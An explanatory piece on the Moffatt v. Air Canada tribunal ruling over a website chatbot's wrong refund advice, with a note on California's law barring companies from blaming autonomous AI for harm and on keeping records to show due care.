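In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares after their grandmother's death. The chatbot told them they could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the partial refund.

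Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

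The case shows that a link to the correct policy may not protect a company from a wrong answer beside it. It doesn't show that retrieval failed, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, an article from the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Contact with a person didn't prevent the mistake either. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee on the day they booked the first flight, and there is no evidence that the employee told Moffatt whether they could apply later.

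The ruling has limited legal weight. The tribunal handles small claims of up to $5,000, according to *it was my chatbot not me*, by the law firm Lerners. The decision also concerned a false statement, not a payment or account change that an agent made by itself.

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Companies can still raise other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

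Good records could support those defences. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but the tribunal rejected the claim because the airline hadn't supplied the terms. A shop that logs the policy version, the result of each software check and the name of anyone who approved a refund would at least have evidence of the care it took.
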